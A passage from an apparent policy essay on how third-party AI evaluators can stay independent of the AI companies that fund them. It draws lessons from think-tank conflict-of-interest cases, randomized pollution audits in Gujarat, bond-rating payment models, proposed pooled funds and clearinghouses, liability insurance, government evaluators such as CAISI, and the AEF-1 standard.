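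Warren exposed a gap in the disclosure, because readers who knew that the sponsor had commented on the outline might have read the study more sceptically. But she was a leading supporter of the policy that Litan had criticised. If an organisation enforces its rules only when a powerful critic complains, its scholars may learn to avoid annoying such critics, which is another kind of dependence. An AI evaluator could face the same pressure from a company, a senator or an AI safety campaigner who disliked a finding and went looking for a breach of the evaluator's rules.

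Brookings still restricts the use of its title, but its current policy allows scholars to use it when needed to identify them and asks for a disclaimer that the views are their own. Litan could argue that his footnote came close to meeting that standard.

### Corporate donors in 2016

The next investigation is more relevant to lab-funded evaluators because the donors were companies. *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (Lipton and Williams, 2016) is based on thousands of pages of internal memos and correspondence from Brookings and its donors. The home builder Lennar had given Brookings $400,000. Brookings promoted Lennar's $8 billion redevelopment in San Francisco, offered to help the company get national press coverage, and made the Lennar executive in charge of the project a nonresident senior fellow.

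JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, gave Brookings $15.5 million, most of it for a programme on trade and city economies. Under the contract, Brookings would control the conclusions of its reports and would not help the bank win business. But Brookings staff also tracked the programme's press coverage for the bank. In one memo, they reported more than a hundred media mentions, 90% of which named JPMorgan.

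A donor can have this kind of influence even when the scholar has the final word. The donor pays for a subject that suits it, the scholar writes freely about that subject, and Brookings publicises the result more than it otherwise would. An AI company could similarly fund an evaluator to study a risk that the company's own models handle well. Every report might be accurate, but the evaluator would have less time for risks that the company would prefer it not study.

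Brookings executives answered that they and their donors shared goals such as reviving cities, and that scholars had also praised projects by developers who had not donated. Fortune (2016) quotes Brookings's complaint that the reporters had "cherry picked phrases". But Brookings's executive vice president, Martin Indyk, accepted that the Lennar fellowship had created the "appearance of a conflict of interest". Brookings did not renew the fellowship, changed the language it used with donors and stopped taking anonymous gifts from companies.

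Lipton and Williams also found a case at another think tank that shows why a company might pay for a good reputation. Bryan McGrath, a former naval officer, offered to write a paid study for Huntington Ingalls, the only American builder of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. The company declined. After he joined the Hudson Institute, it paid $100,000 towards a study there and could suggest changes to early drafts. "A think tank has more prestige," McGrath explained. He had always favoured aircraft carriers, so the company was paying for the same opinion to come from a more trusted source. Hudson's report did not mention the funding until it was revised months after publication.

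### John Allen's resignation in 2022

John Allen, a retired Marine general, was a senior fellow at Brookings before he became its president in late 2017. In June 2022 the Associated Press discovered court filings in which an FBI agent said there was "substantial evidence" that Allen had knowingly broken a foreign lobbying law. The agent alleged that in June 2017, during a diplomatic crisis between Qatar and its neighbours, Allen had advised Qatari leaders on influencing American policy and promoted their views to White House officials and members of Congress. Responsible Statecraft's *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar* (2022) adds that he allegedly used his Brookings email account for the work.

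Brookings put Allen on leave the day after the first report, and he resigned within the week. He denied wrongdoing, and prosecutors never charged him. In January 2023 his lawyer said the Justice Department had dropped the investigation, according to *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says* (Suderman and Mustian, 2023).

The conflict-of-interest policy had existed since 2008, but it was the FBI that investigated the trip and journalists who made the investigation public. Brookings told its staff that the trip was personal and took place before Allen became president, and that its policies stopped donors from directing research (The Washington Times, 2022). This statement defended the research but didn't explain how someone who had allegedly worked for a major donor's government went on to lead the institution for more than four years.

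Politicians from both parties were critical. Republican senators including Grassley and Cornyn wrote to the attorney general about enforcing the law on foreign agents (Grassley, Cornyn and colleagues, 2022). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said Brookings's policies appeared to have been "a complete and unmitigated failure" in Allen's case, and asked the think tank to publish all its funding agreements with foreign entities (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2022).

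Brookings bans any work that would require registration as a foreign agent and makes staff take training on the subject. The chair of the board decides whether to approve the president's outside activities, after consulting the chair of the audit committee. Brookings does not date these rules, so some may be older than the scandal.

In all four cases, Brookings had some relevant rule or policy, but people outside it forced it to address the problem. They could do so because they had foreign government records, internal memos, court filings or a senator's power to ask questions. Outsiders have much less information about AI evaluation, where the contracts are mostly private and the evidence is confidential. An evaluator could therefore keep an undeserved reputation for independence longer than Brookings could.

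### What opposing members can do

Mixed leadership is supposed to catch such problems earlier by putting people with opposing loyalties inside the organisation. If important decisions need votes from more than one camp, either camp might veto a biased one. A member who loses a vote could resign and explain why, or leak the story, and colleagues who expect this may behave better. When opposing members agree, they could vouch for the result to people who would not otherwise believe it.

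A board member's endorsement is persuasive because it is risky for the member. A Republican who signs a report that Democrats like may lose friends, so other Republicans can infer that the evidence was strong. This works only if the member has their own reputation to lose. If an organisation picks an agreeable Republican whom other Republicans ignore, its board will include both parties, but that member's signature is unlikely to persuade other Republicans.

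Trustees also need to see how the work is done. A trustee who receives only a finished report cannot tell whether a sponsor commented on the outline. Trustees of an AI evaluator might need access to contracts, early drafts and lists of redactions, but confidentiality terms with the AI company could prevent both that access and leaks.

Most importantly, the members have to disagree about the matter they are judging. Democrats and Republicans had no obvious reason to take different sides over Qatar's donations or Lennar's building project. A board split evenly between the two parties might have approved both, particularly if most of its members came from businesses that also gave money to think tanks.

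The Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank, made balance between the parties its purpose. Four former Senate majority leaders founded it in 2007: Republicans Howard Baker and Bob Dole, and Democrats Tom Daschle and George Mitchell. It often appoints a leader from each party to run a project. In 2010, for example, Pete Domenici, a former Republican senator, and Alice Rivlin, who had been Clinton's budget director, led its task force on the national debt. They agreed on a plan that combined tax increases with spending cuts, and each could defend it to their own party. Their support made the plan respectable, but Congress did not adopt it.

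This approach suits questions on which the two sides can bargain, but an AI evaluator has to answer factual questions. If one camp thinks there is a high risk that a model will deceive its developers and the other thinks the risk is negligible, compromising does not bring them closer to the truth. Members from opposing camps are more useful for checking that the evaluator ran the right tests and described the results accurately.

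### Balance required by law

Congress requires party balance at several federal agencies. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. It needs four votes to open an investigation, so neither party can use it against the other. But when the commissioners split three to three over a complaint, the case usually goes no further. In spring 2025, departures left the commission with three members, too few to open an investigation.

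Deadlock benefits one side. At the election commission, it benefits the politician or group accused of breaking the law. With AI evaluation, who benefits depends on whether the company needs approval to release a model. If the company needs approval, deadlock delays the release, even of a safe model, but if the company may release the model unless its evaluator objects, deadlock helps the company.

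The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, avoids an even split between parties. It has up to five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, as the law firm Wiley explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026). The majority can act, and the minority can see the documents and publish dissents. For most of the commission's history, a president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

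President Trump removed both Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without claiming any such cause. One of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court ruled against her six to three on 29 June 2026, overturning a 1935 precedent (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In a separate case, the president did not win the same power over a Federal Reserve official (National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

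The ruling was about dismissal, not the party cap. But the cap only limits how many seats one party may hold and doesn't require a president to fill the rest, so a president can now dismiss the opposing party's commissioners and leave their seats empty. Lathrop GPM's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Law Barring Termination of FTC Commissioners Without Cause* says the old terms had created a "relatively independent bi-partisan commission" and that the decision gives an administration more control over the agency's agenda.

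An evaluator with a mixed board would have the same weakness if its founder or main donor could remove trustees at will. A private evaluator's bylaws could prevent this, however, because the Court's decision concerned the president's power over federal officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that the Slaughter decision will help erode agencies' neutral technical oversight, so Congress should pay more attention to private evaluators and how government supervises them.

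### What makes readers believe research

Researchers can test how much a source's name matters by changing only the name. Carey Doberstein, a political scientist, ran this experiment on civil servants in British Columbia, Canada. He published the results in *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein, 2017) and described them for general readers in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* in Public Health Post.

The civil servants read excerpts from studies of the minimum wage and of income splitting, which lets couples share income for tax purposes. They rated each excerpt on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not credible at all". Half of them saw the true source, while Doberstein randomly switched the sources for the other half.

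An excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, received the lowest average rating of the minimum wage studies. Its odds of a higher rating nearly quadrupled when readers believed that University of Toronto academics had written it. A study by Toronto economists did well when correctly attributed, but its odds of a higher rating fell by 68% when Doberstein attributed it to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-wing think tank.

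Overall, readers trusted academics most, then think tanks, then advocacy groups. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016) reports the same pattern among 701 analysts in four provinces. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017), a replication in three other provinces, confirmed the original findings, including that readers gave much less credit to sources they saw as ideological.

A source with a known leaning therefore loses credibility before anyone judges its evidence. Doberstein thought the civil servants were sensible to consider the source but perhaps relied on it too heavily. The experiments measured what readers believed, not whether the studies were right. They also don't show how much of the Fraser Institute's lower credibility came from its politics and how much from being a think tank. Canadian civil servants may not react like American politicians or AI users.

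Taking a position may damage credibility less than having a partisan name. *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (a 2017 US survey experiment) found no significant loss of credibility for scientists who supported particular policies. Evaluators who call for AI regulation might also keep their credibility, although readers may judge an individual scientist more generously than an organisation.

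*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim et al., 2012) tested how doctors respond to being told who funded a drug trial. American doctors read summaries of trials of three drugs, all invented. The study randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency, or didn't mention funding. The 269 doctors who replied could tell strong trials from weak ones, but their odds of being more willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the NIH had. The difference was similar for strong and weak trials.

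If readers of AI evaluations behave like those doctors, a lab-funded evaluator could do excellent work, disclose its funding honestly and still lose much of its audience's trust. Disclosure helps readers decide how sceptical to be, but it can make an honest evaluator look worse than one that doesn't disclose, which is a good reason to require disclosure from everyone. The Quincy Institute, a think tank, wants Congress to require nonprofits that seek to influence policy to name every corporate or government donor that gives more than $10,000.

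### Which camp AI evaluators seem to belong to

No comparable experiment has varied the evaluator's name on an AI evaluation, so the evidence about evaluators' reputations is mostly anecdotal. Most of it is complaints, reported by Curi, that evaluators are too close to the top AI companies and, in METR's case, also to effective altruism.

These camps don't correspond to political parties, since both parties include people who worry about AI and people who want to build it quickly. A board of three Democrats and three Republicans would still look one-sided to a White House official who thought the danger of advanced AI was exaggerated if all six members considered it grave. It would also look one-sided to a critic of the industry if all six had previously worked at Anthropic.

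Fathom, a group that works on AI assurance, describes itself in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* as "Independent. Nonpartisan. Nonprofit." and says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies. These statements address suspicions about party loyalty and corporate money. But Fathom says philanthropists fund it, and a reader who distrusts effective altruism would want to know which ones.

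The two complaints about METR lead people to expect opposite errors, so no single finding can satisfy both groups of critics. When METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, someone who thought METR was too close to Anthropic could call the finding too lenient. A critic of effective altruism had more reason to believe it, because they expected METR to overstate the risk. An alarming report would have the reverse effect. To satisfy both groups, METR would need a record of findings in both directions and a way for each group to check how it reached them.

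The alternatives proposed in Washington also reflect a search for someone outside the usual camps. Curi reports that one former Trump adviser suggested John Carmack, a famous programmer. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review one another's models. Rivals have the expertise and no wish to flatter each other, so their approval would have some credibility. But their criticism would be hard to trust for the same reason, and each company would get a close look at a competitor's secrets.

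## Separating who pays from who chooses the evaluator

Neither charity law nor Brookings's rules would stop an AI company from choosing its own evaluator, agreeing the fee and hiring someone else next time. A company with these powers can reward a mild report without asking for one. The company could instead pay a fee or levy to a separate body, which would select the evaluator, set its pay and decide whether to use it again. The money would still come from the company, but the evaluator would no longer need the company's approval to keep earning it.

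Audited businesses rarely give up these powers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Even the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, left this arrangement in place. It put the auditors of listed companies under a new oversight board and restricted the other services they could sell to audit clients. Three former SEC chairmen wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

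### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and file a report with the state regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards much like those now proposed for AI. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and limited each team to 15 plants. A firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports.

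The audits were still nearly useless. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try something different. They took all 473 plants that the rules covered in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. The system had four parts:

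1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

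Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, to see how honest the ordinary audits were. For particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% of them above it. The auditors had reported most plants at 75% to 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

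| Share of particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeated readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system they were about 80% less likely to do so. They still reported too many results just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

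Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, which gave them different incentives. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Think tanks with mixed leadership, by contrast, try to earn trust by choosing the right people.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

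Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act harshly against them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit. More truthful AI evaluations would similarly do little to change a company's conduct if nobody acted on bad results.

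### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool and the repeated readings together because there were too few plants to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each contributed. The pool also paid much more than plants did, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of separating payment from choice.

Duflo and colleagues think that some parts of the reform would have failed alone. If a pool had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have kept looking for lenient ones. If the researchers had assigned auditors but let the fee fall below the cost of the work, auditors would have had to skip measurements. Without repeated readings, an auditor could have kept the higher fee, or shared it with the plant, without changing how they audited.

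The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Auditors apparently became more willing to report bad news once they were paid for accuracy. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus began for everyone at once, so another simultaneous change could have contributed. The researchers also found tentative signs that audit firms reported more accurately on plants under the old system after the colleges had recently checked one of the firms' clients.

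The researchers raised the money for the pool and the plants paid nothing into it, so the experiment did not directly test audits funded by the audited companies. An auditor on a flat fee has little reason to care where the pool gets its money, but that could change if contributors could influence the people who run the pool.

Repeated readings would be harder to arrange for AI. A plant's pollution has a true level, which an engineer can measure again ten days later at the same outlet. A second AI evaluator could rerun a benchmark or try to break the same safeguards if the company gave it the same access. But if one evaluator calls a risk "plausible" and the other calls it "unlikely", nobody can look up the right answer and pay a bonus to whoever was closer. A fund for AI evaluation could copy Gujarat's pool and assignment fairly easily, but it might get much weaker results without some way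 to check the evaluators' work.

### Bond ratings after 1974

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations in this respect, because a rating is a judgement about how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay Standard and Poor's (S&P) for its bond ratings. In July 1974 S&P began charging the issuers, the organisations that sell bonds to borrow money. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

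*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used S&P's switch from charging investors to charging issuers as a natural experiment, comparing S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's. The difference disappeared once issuers paid both. Any change in economic conditions over those years should have affected both agencies' ratings.

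S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees, or whose issuers had weaker credit and so needed a good rating more. A summary of the research in Jiang, Stanford and Xie's *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011) put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer around $51,000 a year in interest. A reader could hardly have spotted the increase in any one rating, and the researchers could detect it only because Moody's had rated the same bonds.

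In Gujarat, better incentives corrected fabrication. The bond ratings suggest that payment can also affect professional judgement, at least where the payer has the most at stake. But when issuers started paying for ratings, they also gained bargaining power, so this study doesn't separate the effect of paying from the effect of being able to withhold future business. It also doesn't show that the earlier, lower ratings were more accurate, only that ratings rose.

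Investors have their own interests in credit ratings, since a bond's owner may want a high rating and someone hoping to buy it cheaply may prefer a low one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a study in which participants' ratings leaned towards the client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Evaluators paid by a group campaigning against AI could similarly face pressure to overstate risk.

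Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop among agencies for the highest rating, but argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings would not by itself make them more accurate. This is plausible, because an agency with no reason to inflate ratings may still have little reason to work hard. Auditors in Gujarat were paid a flat fee and also had reason to expect that their work would be checked.

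### A common fund for AI evaluation

Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding, so it agrees with critics that having a company pay its own evaluator is a weakness. The company wrote that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", and Stanciuc reported that Anthropic was itself paying Accenture because neither alternative existed yet.

Still, Anthropic could have given up the choice of evaluator without a pooled fund. It could have paid the full cost itself and asked a university or foundation to choose the evaluator and manage the contract. But that intermediary would have had its own reasons to keep Anthropic happy, while a fund with many contributors should depend less on any one of them.

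*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes such a fund. Koivula and Tlaie both hold fellowships at organisations that work on AI risk. Their model is TÜV, Germany's safety inspection system, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers.

AI companies would pay the fund a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05%, which they calculated would be about $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. That is comparable to what large American companies pay for their financial audits, and the payments would rise as AI companies spent more. Philanthropists could also contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, would bring the founding members together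 and provide the first money.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would list qualified assessors, who would need good security and red-teaming experience, and then select and pay them. A company could not end an assessor's contract because it disliked a report. After a set period, the fund would move each assessor to another company. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

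The largest contributors might come to control the fund. Suppose four companies spend $100 billion, $100 billion, $40 billion and $19 billion on AI. At 0.05% of spending, they would pay $50 million, $50 million, $20 million and $9.5 million, so the two largest would provide 77% of the money. If either left, the fund would lose almost 40% of its income. If one threatened to leave, the fund's managers might start sending it assessors known for being easy to work with, even if nobody told them to.

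The companies could reduce this danger by committing the money several years in advance. A law that made contributions compulsory would go further, because no company could threaten to leave. But if the companies chose most of the fund's board members, they would regain much of the influence they had given up by paying into a pool.

Koivula and Tlaie recognise that money is only part of the problem and that assessors also need sufficient access. The fund could send an assessor to OpenAI, but unless OpenAI had agreed to terms in advance, it would still decide which data the assessor saw and which findings the assessor could publish. METR took no fee for its investigation at OpenAI, yet its concern for future cooperation still affected the report. A common fund would not have changed that, but it could help by requiring every member to accept the same rules on access and redaction before it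 assigned an assessor.

Such a fund would also have to compete with the companies' own contracts. Anthropic's planned spending on its work with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution that Koivula and Tlaie estimated. Unless contributions to the fund were much larger, companies could pay their share and still spend much more on evaluators they chose themselves.

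### A federal clearinghouse

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh want the government to match evaluators with AI companies. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), they point out that AI companies rely on their own tests or on vendors they select, whereas makers of cars, toys, aircraft and drugs cannot simply certify their own products as safe.

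Under the plan, AI companies that opted in would pay a fee to support the system. The government would oversee auditing firms directly and accredit those that met minimum standards. A neutral clearinghouse would assign an accredited auditor to each audit. A company could not replace its auditor with a friendlier one, and an auditing firm that lost its accreditation would presumably lose all its assignments.

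Having someone other than the company assign the evaluator matters more than accreditation. Gujarat already certified auditors, limited their workload and required rotation, and plants still bought false reports. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but an accredited firm that wants to be hired again has the same incentive to be lenient as any other.

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues similarly argue in *Public vs Private Bodies* that auditors appointed by a public body can be highly independent, because they need to impress that body, not the company, to be selected again. But they add that many of these auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work. Accenture would share this problem.

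Making the fee voluntary weakens the plan. The plants in Gujarat's new system did not choose to join it, and they risked closure if they failed to submit an audit. An AI company that expected a harsh evaluation could stay out of the clearinghouse, or leave when its contract allowed. The companies most willing to join might be those with the least to hide. Customers or insurers could press the others to join by insisting on an evaluation from the clearinghouse, but that would work only if they could tell it apart from one the company had bought.

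Random assignment may also give evaluators work they are not good at. Auditors in Gujarat were largely interchangeable because they measured a standard list of pollutants with the same technology, but AI evaluators specialise. If a lottery assigned an interpretability firm such as Goodfire to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the evaluation would be impartial but might not be very useful.

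The clearinghouse could hold a separate lottery within each speciality, but some specialities have only a few qualified organisations. In Gujarat, by contrast, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the study during the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it needed. If a lottery had only two AI evaluators, everyone would almost know the result in advance, and if one of them had a conflict of interest, the other would be the only choice.

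Garcia and Siegel Singh ask for neutral assignment, which need not be random. Officials could match each evaluator's skills to the job, but companies would then have a reason to lobby those officials. Publishing the reasons for each choice would help outsiders notice if one company kept getting the same sympathetic evaluator.

Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that when auditors must invest in understanding a client, assignments of more than a year may be better than annual ones. METR's staff at Anthropic would lose much of what they had learned if a clearinghouse moved them every few months. But they would also make more friends there the longer they stayed, so the clearinghouse would have to give up some expertise to keep them from getting too close to the company.

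Setting the fee is another problem. A flat fee worked in Gujarat because most plants needed similar measurements, but the cost of studying an AI system depends on how many transcripts the evaluator must read and how much computing power the study uses, and unexpected findings can raise it. If the fee were too low, an evaluator might stop as soon as it had enough for a respectable report. The clearinghouse could pay for extra work when an evaluator gave good reasons for it, as long as the company had no part in that decision.

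Besides the *Slaughter* decision, Garcia and Siegel Singh cite *Loper Bright* as a reason not to rely on federal agencies alone. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Private auditors would keep the technical work away from political appointees. But the government would still accredit and assign the auditors, so an administration could try to use those decisions to protect or punish an AI company.

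### Compulsory liability insurance

Another approach, compulsory liability insurance, lets the company keep choosing its evaluator but makes leniency expensive for the evaluator. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes it as an alternative to having the government license private verifiers and letting AI companies select and pay one of them, as under a bill now before Congress. Supporters of licensing think that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and that competition will improve them. The paper objects that verifiers paid by the companies may have a financial reason to relax their standards.

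An AI company would have to buy insurance against the harm its models might cause to others, and could choose its insurer. Before agreeing to cover the company, the insurer would examine its models and safety practices, or pay a specialist to do so. The insurer could then charge more for a risky model, insist on better safeguards or refuse cover. The company could move to another insurer, but any insurer that is too lenient may have to pay for the damage, whereas a verifier would still keep its fee.

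An insurer may even value safety more than its customer does. In another article, the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant. This also protects the neighbours, which doesn't benefit the homeowner but does benefit an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood, because it will have fewer claims to pay. An insurer that covered several AI companies could similarly benefit from research that made all of their models safer.

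However, insurers need to know how often accidents happen and what they cost. Early cyber insurers also lacked this information, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Most organisations did not have to report attacks such as ransomware, and kept quiet for fear of lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Most early policies covered only data breaches, because state laws required companies to report those, which gave insurers some data.

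CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers often cannot see which AI models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price risk without developing good ways to verify their customers' security. If AI insurance followed the same path, an AI company could pay a high premium for years without anyone examining its models closely.

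Insurers may not want to sell this cover either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the technology was too much of a "black box". If the law required cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect stop companies from developing AI, so legislators would be under pressure to set the required amount low.

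Insurance is even less suited to very large disasters. An insurer with $5 billion can lose at most $5 billion, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion accident than a $10 billion one. Many of the risks that METR and Apollo study are of this kind.

Trout (2024) proposes a government programme for AI disasters. Developers of models above a certain size would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it). No company could shop around for a lower price. But if the fee depended only on effective compute, careful and reckless companies would pay the same for models of the same size, so the programme would still need evaluators to tell them apart.

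Insurance gives the public less information than the other designs do. An insurer evaluates a model to protect its own money and has no obvious reason to publish what it finds. Outsiders could infer from a low premium that the insurer was not very worried about claims, but they could not infer whether the model was likely to cause harms that rarely lead to lawsuits.

### Government evaluators

Governments can also pay for evaluations through taxes and have their own staff carry them out. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI renegotiated agreements under which CAISI tests their models before release, including in classified settings (Nextgov, *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, 2026). The companies do not pay CAISI, choose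 its staff or decide who leads it. But the agreements are voluntary, so the companies can still decline to give CAISI access.

Politicians have influence over CAISI that the companies lack. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May, the Commerce Department removed details of the testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

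This may not have affected the evaluators' technical judgement, but outsiders could no longer read the results. CAISI also had little part in the administration's decisions to restrict two Anthropic models and delay one from OpenAI, although it had apparently tested at least one of the Anthropic models shortly beforehand. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to follow its advice.

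Burns's removal also shows that a past job can make a government hostile to an evaluator, even if the same job might make the evaluator seem too friendly to a company. Public money does not remove such ties to the industry. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer names as CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI.

Stein and colleagues compared how public bodies and private firms divide auditing work in nine settings, including aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. They found that public bodies tend to do more of the work where the risks are serious and the information is sensitive. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could check a company's governance and security, and test models from the outside, under public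 supervision. Stein and colleagues did not measure which division of work produces the most accurate audits.

They estimate that a public body may need hundreds of employees to do this in a jurisdiction as large as the United States. Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. That would pay for 75 staff at $200,000 each a year, with nothing left for computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its actual staff. It also has no direct regulatory powers, but recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several vulnerabilities that it found and none that CAISI found.

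The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with AI companies for staff, which ordinary government offices struggle to do. Its researchers would evaluate models and develop measurement methods. They would depend on the Commerce Department rather than on commercial clients, and the department could pressure them through their budget, as a company can through its fees. A budget fixed for several years and a legal right to publish would make that harder.

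## Independence rules already written for AI evaluators

AI companies or governments would have to set up a common fund or a clearinghouse. In the meantime, evaluators have written their own independence rules. These rules forbid a few arrangements, such as fees that depend on the result, and rely on disclosure for most other ties. Evaluators usually decide for themselves whether they have complied.

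### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves. METR completed one for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The Forum also counts an evaluation by Transluce and a set of principles from SecureBio as early uses of the standard.

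Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes the clauses on control and disclosure in order to criticise them. Transluce describes another clause in its own policy. Together they require the following:

- Under section 2.2, the company whose system is under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Under section 2.3, the evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and put it into practice.
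- Under section 2.4, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. More detailed items cover equity and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

An evaluator that a company controls fails section 2.2 even if it discloses that control, but an evaluator with a conflict of interest can satisfy section 2.4 by disclosing the conflict and continuing the evaluation. Even the question about current jobs is in section 2.4, so a "yes" seems to call for an explanation rather than disqualify the evaluation.

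Control is also a narrow test of independence. Anthropic does not control Accenture, a far larger company, so Accenture could probably meet section 2.2 while selling services built on Claude. Anthropic also writes that evaluators should not depend on it financially, which is a stricter condition. A small nonprofit with an independent board might be outside its one big client's control but still have to close if that client left.

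The checklist has a practical advantage over a general promise to be independent because readers can compare two evaluators' answers to the same question, and an evaluator that leaves a question blank will look evasive. But an evaluator can answer a narrow question truthfully and disclose nothing more, which is the weakness Bak-Coleman criticizes.

### Evaluators' own policies on money

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have taken different positions on whether an evaluator may accept a company's money.

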